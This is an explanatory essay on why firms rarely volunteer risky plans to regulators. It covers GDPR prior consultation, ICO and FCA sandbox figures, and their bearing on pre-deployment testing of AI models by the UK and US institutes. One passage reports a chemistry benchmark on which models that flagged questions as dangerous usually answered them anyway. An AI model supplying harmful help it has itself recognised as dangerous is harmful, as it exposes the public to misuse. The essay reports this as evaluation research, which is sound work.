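# Why firms avoid voluntary consultation with regulators, and what that means for pre-deployment testing of AI models

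## What does it mean to consult a regulator before acting?

Voluntary consultation with a regulator means that a firm chooses to show a public authority a risky plan before carrying it out. European data protection law has a procedure for this, financial regulators run trial schemes for new products, and since 2023 the British and American governments have invited AI companies to submit new models for testing before release. Officials want to hear about dangers while the plan can still change. The firm gets early advice, but it may face delay and have to tell a powerful body things that body would not otherwise know.

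Facebook had such a choice in early 2020, when it was about to launch a dating feature in the European Union. Its European base is in Ireland, so it deals with the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) on data protection. According to the *DPC statement on Facebook dating feature* (2020), Facebook first told the DPC about the feature on 3 February, ten days before the planned launch, and sent no paperwork. The missing papers included the impact assessment, a written study of risks to people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires one before a firm begins high-risk processing of personal data. "Processing" covers almost anything a firm does with information about identifiable people, from storing an address to matching two users for a date.

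The DPC sent officers to Facebook's Irish offices to speed up the handover of documents, and on the evening of 11 February the company told the regulator that it had postponed the launch. The word "blocked" in The Independent's headline, *Facebook Dating launch blocked amid concerns over people's personal data*, is too strong, because the regulator described Facebook postponing the launch after the officers' visit.

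Facebook gave a different account. In The Irish Times' *Facebook halts launch of dating service after row with Irish data regulator*, the company said that it had shared the assessment when the Data Protection Commission (DPC) requested it, and appeared to suggest that it had no duty to volunteer it. That position is defensible on the wording of the law. The DPC's *Prior Consultation* explains that a firm must normally consult only when its own assessment shows a high risk that its safeguards cannot deal with, so Facebook had no such duty if it judged its safeguards to be enough. But officials could not check that judgement without the assessment, which Facebook had not yet given them on 3 February.

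### Five kinds of contact with an authority

The rule at issue in the Facebook case is Article 36 of the GDPR. It sets up prior consultation, in which a firm asks a data protection authority for advice before starting risky processing of personal data. A firm must consult if the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after accounting for its planned safeguards, is high. For example, a shop chain that wanted cameras to recognise known shoplifters would have to consult if its assessment still showed a high risk to ordinary customers after every precaution it could take.

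In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises a firm's trial of a new product for a limited time, sometimes with relief from rules or fines. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 that lets companies try out new financial services on a limited number of real customers.

Self-reporting means telling an authority about a breach that has already happened, as when a member of a price-fixing cartel confesses to the competition authority in the hope of escaping a fine. Consultation takes place before the firm acts, but in both cases the firm would be giving evidence about itself to people who can punish it.

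When the law requires formal approval, a firm cannot act until the regulator agrees. For instance, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, though the company can choose how early to talk to the agency.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model before its public release, in this context by a body outside the company that built it. The companies concerned are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The testers are often AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models. Two of them matter most for what follows: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still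 unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

An evaluation can be a long exam. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one with 600 chemistry questions, which the company Scale AI developed with the American institute. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses, and are meant to measure how much a model would help someone without training. Scale keeps them private so that models cannot learn the answers in advance. It tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that even those that flagged a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. A lab that learns this early enough can retrain the model or add a filter before release.

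### Three questions for comparing schemes

For a firm deciding whether to come forward, these schemes differ mainly in who decides whether it must, what the authority may do with what it learns, and what the firm gets in return.

At one extreme, the law decides whether a firm must consult, as it does for a new medicine, whatever the company thinks of its own product. At the other, the firm decides. Facebook did so with the dating feature, because its duty to consult depended on its own assessment of the risks. A legislature can also move a scheme from one extreme towards the other. Irish law, for example, allows regulations to name types of processing for which a firm must consult the Data Protection Commission, however the firm assesses its residual risk.

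A firm's lawyers probably worry most about what the authority may do with the information. The DPC gives written advice to a firm that consults it, but warns that it may also use any of its investigative, corrective or enforcement powers. The firm is therefore documenting a serious risk it could not remove for a body that can order it to stop. Some schemes address this with a safe harbour, a promise in law or policy that the authority will not use information given voluntarily to punish the firm that gave it.

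An authority that cannot punish firms is less threatening to consult, but it may still pass on what it learns. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the new institute would share its findings "as appropriate" with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. A lab could reasonably ask which findings the institute would share and how soon.

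What a firm gets in return ranges from a legal right to almost nothing. Approval lets a drug company sell its product. Prior consultation yields advice, but the DPC commits to a written response where the plan looks unlawful or the firm seems to have handled the risks badly, so a firm with a sound plan should not count on a letter saying so. Labs get test results. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, UK AISI's findings help companies strengthen their safeguards and decide how to deploy a model. A lab could not easily buy some of these results elsewhere because, as ministers argued when they founded the institute, national security tests need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

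| Kind of scheme | Who decides that the firm must come? | What may the authority do with what it learns? | What does the firm get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consultation | Usually the firm, by judging its own residual risk | Advise, investigate, order changes or use other enforcement powers | Written advice |
| Regulatory sandbox | Nobody; the firm applies and the regulator chooses whom to admit | Supervise the trial and end it; relief from its other powers varies by scheme | A supervised trial and guidance, sometimes relief from rules or fines |
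| Self-reporting | The firm, unless a law makes reporting compulsory | Investigate and punish the breach, within any promise of leniency | Often a lighter penalty, sometimes none |
| Formal approval | The law | Refuse, or approve with conditions | Permission to go ahead |
| Pre-deployment testing by UK AISI or CAISI | The lab, by agreeing to share a model | Advise the lab and inform others in government; neither institute can block a release | Test results, and help with safeguards |

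The entries for sandboxes and self-reporting describe common designs, but individual schemes vary. In every row except formal approval, a firm that doesn't contact the regulator can usually launch its product on schedule.

### Two meanings of "voluntary"

"Voluntary" can describe two legally different situations. In one, no duty exists. Pre-deployment testing in Britain is an example. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the labs' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. A lab that declines to share a model with UK AISI therefore breaks no rule on testing.

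In the other situation a duty exists, but the firm alone judges whether it applies. Prior consultation normally works this way. A firm must consult if its residual risk is high, but it rates that risk itself. If it rates the risk too low, whether by honest mistake or for convenience, and doesn't consult, it breaks the law. The authority will find out only if something prompts it to look, such as a complaint, a leak, or a phone call ten days before a launch.

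Any count of the firms that come forward has to treat these situations separately. The natural measure is uptake, the share of eligible firms that use a scheme. Where no duty exists, it is fairly clear which firms are eligible. For model testing, that is any frontier lab with a model to release. If a lab does not come forward, either it chose not to or the institute lacked the time and staff to test its model. Where firms judge for themselves whether they have a duty to consult, outsiders do not know how many had a high residual risk. Ten consultations in a year might mean that ten firms had such a risk and all of them came, or that a thousand had one and most persuaded themselves that it was below the threshold.

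The remedies also differ. If sharing models is purely optional, a government that wants more labs to do it must either make sharing more attractive or create a duty. If a duty already exists but firms judge for themselves whether it applies, the government could instead check more of their assessments or stop leaving the decision to them, as the Irish rules do for named types of processing.

### The British and American institutes

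The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, during the first international AI Safety Summit, building on the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first task was to set up ways to test powerful new models before they launched (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Ministers argued that most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that no outsider could verify the results. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the same abbreviation, and now sits in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

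The UK government wrote in UK AISI's founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions", and would not certify any system as safe. An evaluator there who finds that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack can tell the lab and ministers, but the lab still decides whether to release the model.

The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. According to NIST, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The testing agreements it announced in May 2026 use the earlier name, CAISI.

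According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. They do not include approving or stopping a release. The center is also asked to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it is partly an advocate for the industry whose models it tests.

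CAISI is small for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and reports that it has no permanent director. Its independence is also in some doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. Some critics told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology companies; others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Either way, if a lab shares an unreleased model with CAISI, the results may reach the White House as well as the engineers who ran the tests.

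## How often do firms consult data protection authorities?

AI labs have had to decide whether to show governments their models only since 2023. Firms that handle personal data have faced a similar decision since the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and very few have consulted a data protection authority. Britain's authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), received 30 submissions for prior consultation in just under five and a half years. Other European countries reported between one and ninety each by late 2020, though they probably did not all count the same thing.

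### From impact assessment to ban

The procedure starts with the firm's own impact assessment. Britain kept the GDPR in its law after leaving the EU, and the British text, *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, lists three cases that always require an assessment: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The firm must describe what it wants to do and why, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out its safeguards.

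The firm then rates its residual risk, which determines whether it must consult the regulator. For example, a hospital that wants to share patient scans with a software company may start with a high risk, strip out the names, restrict who can open the files, and rate the remaining risk as medium. Under the ICO's guidance, *Do we need to consult the ICO?*, the hospital then has no duty to consult, so the regulator may never see the assessment.

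The wording of Article 36 is less clear than the guidance. It requires a firm to consult if the assessment shows that the plan would be very risky "in the absence of measures taken by the controller" to reduce the risk (the controller is the organisation that decides how and why to use the data). Read literally, that could cover any plan that would be very risky without safeguards, which is nearly every plan that needs an impact assessment. The ICO and the Polish authority both read it as referring to residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. But a manager who reads the law without the guidance could reasonably be confused.

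A firm that has to consult sends the authority its assessment, along with the purposes and methods of the processing, the safeguards and the role of each company involved. The ICO says within ten days whether it accepts the submission as a prior consultation. If it thinks the plan would break the law, it must give written advice within eight weeks of receiving the request. It can take six more weeks for a complex case if it tells the firm within the first month. These time limits are paused while the ICO waits for missing information. Cases that affect people in EU countries can take longer than fourteen weeks because the ICO may have to work with authorities there. Article 36 does not provide for automatic approval if the ICO fails to reply.

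The ICO may conclude that the firm can go ahead, or advise it to add safeguards first. If it expects the plan to break the law, it can issue a formal warning, and if its concerns are more serious, it can limit or ban the processing. A firm can appeal to a tribunal against a ban, but it can challenge a warning only through judicial review, which covers only how the ICO reached its decision. Fines are not among the outcomes, presumably because a firm that consults in time has not yet done anything with the data.

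A firm that should have consulted and didn't can be fined. Article 83 of the GDPR sets the maximum at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The British maximum is £8.7 million or 2%. Both are half the maximum for breaking the law's basic principles. The authority would have trouble proving this breach, because it would need an assessment in which the firm had rated the remaining risk as high. If the firm had rated the risk too low, the authority would more naturally accuse it of doing a bad impact assessment.

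### The British counts

The best British figures come from replies to freedom of information requests. In one reply, from November 2023, the ICO (2023) gave the number of impact assessments it had received under Article 36(1) and the number that dealt specifically with employees' data.

| Period | Submissions received | Specifically about employees' data |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 to 31 March 2019 | 4 | 0 |
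| April 2019 to March 2020 | 3 | 0 |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 10 | 3 |
| April 2021 to March 2022 | 4 | 1 |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 April to 14 October 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 5 |

The numbers are too small for their rises and falls to mean much. The one peak came in the first year of the pandemic, when the ICO was working with health departments and companies on impact assessments for contact tracing, temperature checks at airports and private testing of staff. Some of the ten submissions, including the three about employees, may have come from that work, but the ICO did not say so.

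Four months earlier, in July 2023, the ICO (2023) had told another requester that in 2022/23 it had "dealt with" four prior consultations involving a high risk that the organisations could not mitigate. The later reply gives six for the same year. The figures are compatible, because six counts all submissions received and four counts only those that the ICO handled and that met the legal test. The ICO may have rejected the other two at the ten-day screening because the remaining risk was not high, or it may still have been reviewing them when the year ended. If it screened them out, the total of 30 also overstates how many consultations the law required.

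The figures stop after October 2023. In June 2025 someone asked the ICO for the assessments that organisations had submitted since 2019, and it refused. The log entry for the case, *IC-389613-Y3P2* (ICO, 2025), gives no count. Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *The ICO at a turning point*, reviewed the ICO's annual report for 2025/26 and found many statistics on other work, including 76,743 data protection complaints, almost double the year before, but they give no count of consultations.

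The most recent EU-level evidence is based on officials' impressions. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 officials from the data protection authorities of all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023, to inform the European Commission's 2024 evaluation of the GDPR. According to FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024), authorities receive "very few requests" for prior consultation. FRA published no national totals, but its finding shows that firms outside Britain rarely consult either.

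These figures do not show what share of the firms required to consult did so, because the number with that duty is unknown. Firms do not routinely file their impact assessments with the authority, and few publish them. Suppose, for illustration, that British organisations completed 10,000 assessments in 2022/23. If one in 2,000 ended with a high residual risk, five organisations had a duty to consult, and the six submissions the ICO counted are consistent with full compliance. If one in fifty did, 200 had the duty, and about 97% of them broke the law by not consulting.

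An authority could narrow the range by requesting a random sample of assessments and re-rating the risks itself. The ICO can already ask for assessments during its investigations, so the main obstacle is probably staff time. FRA's interviewees said complaints were crowding out other work, including investigations the authorities wanted to open on their own initiative.

### Ninety in Finland, one in Germany

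The only comparison between countries is *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, October 2020), written for GDPR.pl, a Polish website on data protection. Osiej and Czarnecki asked EU authorities how many requests they had received, and listed some of the answers alongside the number of fines each authority had imposed.

| Country | Requests for prior consultation | Fines imposed |
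|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | Not given |
| Sweden | 30 | Not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |
| Poland | None that led to advice | 9 |

Finland has about five and a half million people and the United Kingdom about 67 million, so the Finnish figure is more than a hundred times the British one per head. Finnish organisations are unlikely to run a hundred times as many dangerous projects per head, or to be a hundred times as conscientious, so much of the gap probably comes from what each office recorded as a request. Osiej and Czarnecki do not say how the Finnish, Swedish or Croatian authorities decided what to count.

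The ICO's yearly figures show seven submissions by March 2020 and 17 by March 2021, so the British figure of ten by the autumn of 2020 is about right for submissions received since the GDPR took effect. Poland's zero excludes some submissions its authority received. The first request arrived in October 2018, but the authority gave no advice because the paperwork was defective. It also received a few letters headed "request for prior consultation" that turned out to be questions about how the law applied to a particular situation. A less strict authority might have counted all of those letters and reported a small positive number.

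Germany is also hard to assess because it has a separate authority in each federal state, and Osiej and Czarnecki do not report how many of them answered.

Research by Puljak and Koporc (2023) suggests that comparing countries is even harder. They sent a questionnaire to 30 European authorities, and 13 replied. The authorities had no common way of keeping statistics, and some didn't record how many requests for an opinion they received. Italian law requires certain medical research projects to go to the authority under Article 36(1), so an Italian total would include studies that need not go to the regulator elsewhere. Finland reported 132 requests and complaints about scientific research between January 2015 and May 2020, the most of the seven authorities that had a figure. Finnish researchers evidently write to their regulator often, which may have contributed to the country's count of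 90 consultations, though confirming this would require the underlying files.

The survey is therefore good evidence that consultation was rare in several large countries, but it is almost useless for ranking countries by their willingness to consult.

### Why so few?

Perhaps firms do fix their problems, as the law expects. The Polish authority told Osiej and Czarnecki that consultation is meant for an "exceptional situation", in which an organisation cannot bring the risk down with any technology it could reasonably afford. Many firms in that position would redesign the plan or drop it. If so, a working system would produce only a handful of consultations a year, and its main benefit would come from the projects that firms improved before they reached the threshold for consultation.

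Firms may instead be understating risk to avoid a delay, which would leave the same paperwork. The people who write an impact assessment often know the launch date. They also know that a final rating of "high" may delay the launch by eight weeks, or fourteen in a complex case, and that "medium" won't delay it. Without lying, they can count a planned safeguard as if it already worked, or describe a harm as unlikely because it hasn't happened yet. Osiej and Czarnecki suspected that unreliable risk analysis was one reason for the low numbers, but they had no sample of assessments to test this on. The sampling exercise described above would help, especially if a second team rated the same plans without seeing the firms' ratings. If the firms' ratings bunched just under the threshold and the second team rated those plans above it, that would be strong evidence that firms were understating risk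 to avoid consultation.

More testimony points to ignorance as the reason firms don't consult. The officials FRA interviewed thought that many organisations do not fully understand the risks of their own processing, or what they should do about them. They also saw too few impact assessments, and a firm that never writes one never reaches the question of whether to consult. The mislabelled Polish letters also suggest ignorance. But the officials were all regulators explaining why others do not contact their offices, and regulators are more comfortable blaming firms' ignorance than their own reputation.

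Some of the officials did blame their authority's reputation, describing public bodies that had started processing data without consulting because they feared or distrusted the authority. This can't be only a fear of fines, since the GDPR lets each country decide whether its authority may fine public bodies. A ministry may not want another part of the state to tell it that its new database is unlawful.

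Formal requirements can cause a request for consultation to fail. The Polish authority gave no advice on the first request it received, partly because the power of attorney was faulty and the request lacked information that Articles 35 and 36 require. Word of a failed request may also put other firms off. But these requirements are a poor explanation for why so few firms consult authorities across Europe, because other countries have simpler procedures and their authorities also hear from few firms. The ICO, for instance, offers to discuss a plan even when the submission does not qualify as a prior consultation.

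Fear of fines is the most popular explanation, and Osiej and Czarnecki encountered it in their own practice. They wrote that Polish managers were reluctant to contact an authority that seemed increasingly willing to fine. They thought the managers were mistaken, because consulting the authority and receiving an opinion almost eliminates the risk that it will later object. That is too optimistic, because Article 36 provides for advice but doesn't grant the firm immunity.

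Osiej and Czarnecki's comparison of fines with consultations gives only weak support to the managers' fear. Finland had few fines and many requests, while Germany had many fines and a single request, but little of this pattern remains without those two countries. Britain, Latvia and Iceland had each imposed fewer fines than Finland, yet received a small fraction of its requests. Osiej and Czarnecki admitted that they had too little data to establish cause and effect. They also pointed out that frequent consultation might itself reduce the need for fines, because the authority catches problems early.

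The authorities may also have counted requests differently, and the totals are not adjusted for the size of each economy. The comparison includes fines for every kind of breach, so a penalty for a hacked customer database counts as much as one for a reckless new product. A third factor, such as a national habit of settling matters informally with officials, could cause both few fines and many consultations. Following one country over time would give better evidence, because it would show whether consultations fell after its authority began to fine more heavily.

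Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, counted two fines under the British GDPR in 2024-25, against more than 200 each in Germany and Spain. If the number of fines were what deterred firms from consulting, British firms should have been among the most willing in Europe to consult, and on the 2020 figures they were not. One could reply that British fines are rare but large enough to deter firms. According to Bishop and colleagues, the ICO imposed eight in 2025/26, worth £32.4 million in total, including £14.47 million for Reddit over its handling of children's data. This increase would help test whether fines deter consultation if the ICO published its consultation counts for the same years.

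Publicity is a weaker reason to avoid consultation, at least in Britain, because ICO staff commit a criminal offence if they disclose a firm's submission without lawful authority. In July 2023 the ICO relied on that rule to withhold even the titles of the assessments it had received. The main risk for a firm is how the ICO itself will use the information.

### Britain's attempt to make consultation optional

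In September 2021 the British government proposed to abolish the duty to consult. Under the proposal, firms could still choose to approach the ICO before risky processing, and the ICO could treat this as a mitigating factor in any later enforcement. The government wanted a "more proactive, open and collaborative dialogue" between firms and their regulator. It also argued that the existing rule was not working. In its response to the consultation, *Data: a new direction* (2022), it wrote that compliance with Article 36 was low.

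They offered no figure for compliance, and probably could not have calculated one without knowing how many firms had a duty to consult. They could see only that the number of consultations was low. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2023), Sir John Whittingdale, the minister in charge of the resulting bill, told a committee of MPs in May 2023 that the likely causes were unclear legislation and organisations' reluctance to engage directly with the regulator. Both are plausible, but they call for different remedies. Clearer wording would help with the first. Making consultation optional would reduce firms' reluctance only if they were put off by the compulsion rather than by the regulator's powers, which the bill left unchanged.

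The ICO had already objected in its *Response to DCMS consultation “Data: a new direction”* (2021), pointing out that it received few requests, so the rule could hardly be a significant burden on business. By then it had received between 17 and 21 requests, and one in four had led to a formal warning, which is only four or five warnings. None of the firms it warned had abandoned its plan, and the ICO credited its own involvement with getting proper protections into those plans.

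The point about burden is stronger than the government acknowledged, but if few requests arrive because firms are ignoring the law, the rule imposes little burden only because it is failing. The warning rate is more informative. When firms did consult the ICO, it quite often found that their plans were likely to break the law, and the plans could still be changed at that point. That rate can't be applied to the firms that stayed away, because their plans may have been safer or much worse.

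The ICO also said that organisations that wanted to engage with it had sent it more impact assessments since the requirement began. It accepted that the rule needed reform and recommended a more flexible threshold that could adapt to new risks and public concerns and make it easier for firms to recognise when they had to consult.

Academics also criticized the wider package, which would have scrapped the impact assessment in its existing form. In *Data protection in post-Brexit Britain*, Damen, Harkens and colleagues (2021) argued that the government had counted the benefits to business but barely considered the people whose data was at stake. They wrote that if legal uncertainty was the problem, ministers could expand the provisions on impact assessments or issue more guidance. Their argument applies fairly strongly to Article 36, where ministers blamed unclear drafting and then proposed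 to remove the duty to consult.

The government's main evidence that a voluntary system would work came from answers to a question in its consultation exercise. Most of those who answered agreed that organisations were likely to approach the ICO voluntarily if doing so counted in their favour later. Others expected firms to stay reticent, particularly about new or innovative uses of data. The exercise drew 2,924 responses, but the government warned that its summaries covered only the people who chose to answer each question. Respondents were also predicting how organisations would behave under an arrangement that nobody had tried.

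The government went ahead. In committee, the Opposition fought hard for impact assessments but offered little resistance to the change to consultation. Its spokesperson cited the same majority of respondents and called the loosening "not a major concern" on its own, though she worried about its effect combined with weaker assessments.

The UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023) describe a small amendment to Article 83 that would have allowed the Commissioner to consider any relevant prior consultation when imposing a fine. This was much weaker than a safe harbour. The Commissioner could still have fined a firm that had consulted him, and nothing in the notes would have stopped him from holding the consultation against a firm that had asked for advice and then ignored it. Summaries for a wider audience made the offer sound firmer. Jisc, which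 provides digital services to British universities, stated in its guide *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* that voluntary consultation "will be treated as a mitigating factor".

Even a guaranteed discount on fines would have been worth little to most firms, because only a firm that the ICO later fined would benefit. The ICO fined two organisations under the British GDPR in 2024/25, so almost no firm would have received the discount that year. To qualify for it, a firm would have had to give up weeks of its schedule and draw the regulator's attention to its riskiest project.

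A UK Parliament print of the bill from its later stages in the House of Lords still contained the clause. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the July 2024 general election. The new Labour government introduced its own bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025 and kept the duty to consult. Under the ICO's current guidance, updated since the Act's data protection provisions came into force, firms still cannot begin processing until they have consulted the ICO if a high risk remains, and the test for residual risk is unchanged. Britain therefore did not try the voluntary system, and it did not adopt the clearer threshold that the ICO had asked for.

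## Who joins regulatory sandboxes, and why?

The ICO has attracted organisations to its regulatory sandbox, in which its staff help them develop new uses of personal data, much more easily than to prior consultation. For the first round, in 2019, it chose ten projects from 64 applications (Bushell-Embling, 2019, *UK's ICO selects participants for Sandbox beta*). The 64 applications were more than twice the number of prior consultations the ICO received in five and a half years. In both cases an organisation tells the same regulator about an unfinished project, so fear of the ICO can't be the whole reason firms avoid prior consultation.

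### From application to exit

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs the best-documented sandbox. Its *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five tests. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new and benefit consumers. The firm must also be ready to try it on real customers and need the FCA's help to do so.

According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, an initial check of each application takes two or three weeks. Firms that fail it get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. A panel of senior officials then takes another eight to twelve weeks to consider the remaining applications. A firm that passes the initial check therefore waits ten to fifteen weeks in total for an answer, which is no faster than a prior consultation.

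An accepted firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare. If its product involves a regulated activity, such as selling insurance, it must apply for restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the agreed test. Testing usually lasts around six months. The firm then has three months to report its results, and it can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions.

Laka, a bicycle insurer, went through all of this. Its customers paid at the end of each month based on the whole group's claims, so a month with many claims could have brought a large bill. The FCA worked with Laka on safeguards, and the firm capped the monthly premium. It now sells the insurance without restrictions, according to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019).

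Joining a sandbox gives a firm only limited legal protection. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* explains that the authority can relax its own rules for a test but cannot waive national or international law. Where neither a waiver nor formal guidance is possible, it can write a letter promising no enforcement action. The letter lasts only as long as the test, covers only the FCA's own disciplinary powers, and leaves the firm liable to its customers. The FCA also gives "informal steers", its first view of how the rules apply to a product, but firms follow these at their own risk and the FCA may change its mind.

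Few firms seem to have joined for immunity. The FCA's most-used tool in the first year was restricted authorisation, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Most early entrants needed a licence before they could trade, and the sandbox made it easier to get one. The FCA found that it decided sandbox firms' applications about 40% faster than ordinary ones, but the samples were small and the comparison leaves out the weeks of help the firms received before they applied.

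### Ten years of applications

In reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA (2026) gave the number of applications and acceptances since its regulatory sandbox began. The FCA admitted firms in cohorts until 2021, and since then firms have been able to apply at any time.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 to 5 (2016 to 2019) | 375 | 131 | 35% |
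| Cohorts 6 and 7 (2020 and 2021) | 126 | 35 | 28% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The table omits the first three months of 2024, for which the FCA gave no separate figure. The recent acceptance rates may rise, since some applications were still undecided. Nobody knows how many firms were eligible, so the table can't show what share of them applied. But at least 820 applications in ten years show that many firms will take an unfinished product to a powerful regulator if they want what it offers.

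Applications to the FCA's sandbox almost tripled in 2025/26, and an approaching legal requirement probably explains much of the rise. Payments and digital asset firms made 25% of applications in 2024/25 and 41% in 2025/26, according to the FCA's *DI-M01* figures, so they accounted for about half of the increase. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* reports that most applicants in this sector wanted clarity about the rules before September 2026, when the FCA was due to start taking applications for authorisation from cryptoasset firms. Those firms would soon need the FCA's permission anyway, so they lost little by approaching it early.

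In 2025, 87% of the firms that applied to the sandbox or to Innovation Pathways, a sister service that explains the rules, were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. The firms admitted in earlier years were somewhat larger, but still young. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) traced 109 of the 111 companies that entered between 2016 and 2019, and found that at least 79 were no more than seven years old at entry. The start-ups in one of its samples had an average of 19 employees before they entered.

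### Does entry help a firm raise money?

Start-ups often say that the sandbox impresses investors. The best-known evidence is a 2020 study by the economists Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, which they summarised in VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*. They used data on the capital that British financial technology firms raised from the start of 2014 to mid-2019, broken down by investor, to compare firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later.

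In the two years after entering the sandbox, firms raised an average of 15% more capital, or about $700,000 per firm. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%. Smaller and younger firms gained most. After entry, firms also drew more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from abroad, who usually find it harder to judge an unfamiliar British company. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. These results fit the economists' explanation that the FCA's involvement reassures investors and saves firms some of the cost of working out the rules.

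Comparing early entrants with later ones addresses the most obvious selection problem, because every firm in the comparison eventually satisfied the FCA, but it does not account for timing. The FCA admits firms when they have a finished plan, the money to run a test and a product that is nearly ready for customers. A start-up at that stage is also ready to pitch to investors, and might have raised funding that year without the sandbox.

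Hellmann and his colleagues tried to separate the two effects by matching each sandbox firm with another fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms raised capital in 17.4% of quarters and the matched firms in 12.8%. But the sandbox firms had raised capital slightly more often before they entered (19.6% of quarters) than afterwards (16.2%), though the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that the sandbox mainly selects better companies. They got similar results when they compared sandbox firms only with others that entered at different times, a method close to the one Cornelli's team used.

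They attribute part of the disagreement to method, since Cornelli's team allowed the effect of entry to vary with each firm's characteristics. Sample size also matters, because their main fundraising comparison had only 38 sandbox firms, and a 15% gain could easily go unnoticed in so small a group. Selection probably explains much of the sandbox firms' advantage, though a modest benefit for the youngest firms remains plausible.

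The FCA has been less careful in its comparisons. In a report marking ten years of its innovation services, it cited an independent study for the claim that sandbox firms were 50% more likely to raise funding than their peers. The figure matches the one from Cornelli's team, which compared sandbox firms with later entrants, not with similar firms outside the scheme. The FCA's own survival figures also lack a comparison with similar firms. About two years after the first cohort, 76% of the companies it had accepted were still active in Britain, against 57% of those it had turned down, but it had accepted companies partly because they were better prepared.

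Whichever side of this argument is right, founders have a reason to apply if they believe acceptance will impress investors, as many evidently do. Firms told the consultancy Deloitte, whose report Hellmann and his colleagues quote, that acceptance had made them more credible to investors and customers. The FCA now tells firms to avoid "applications seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement", presumably because it has received some.

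### Sandboxes for personal data

Data protection authorities run much smaller schemes. The ICO's sandbox worked with 14 participants between August 2021 and July 2024 (ICO, *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024*, 2024). The CNIL, France's data protection authority, chose four projects for its 2023 round on AI in public services and helped four others (CNIL, *Artificial intelligence and public services “sandbox”*, 2023). Its next round was for products aimed at older people. The call for applications offered three places (CNIL, *Bac à sable Silver économie (économie des seniors)*, 2024), but OSO-AI (2025), a company that makes sound detectors for carers, reported that it was one of six chosen.

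Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, received 25 applications for four places in its first round, according to MSSP Alert's *Regulatory sandboxes gain traction with European data protection authorities*. It was still taking four projects at a time in its fifth round, in December 2023, according to DataGuidance's *Norway*. About one applicant in six got a place in the first British and Norwegian rounds. These schemes are small because the authorities can handle only a few projects at once, so their size is poor evidence of low demand.

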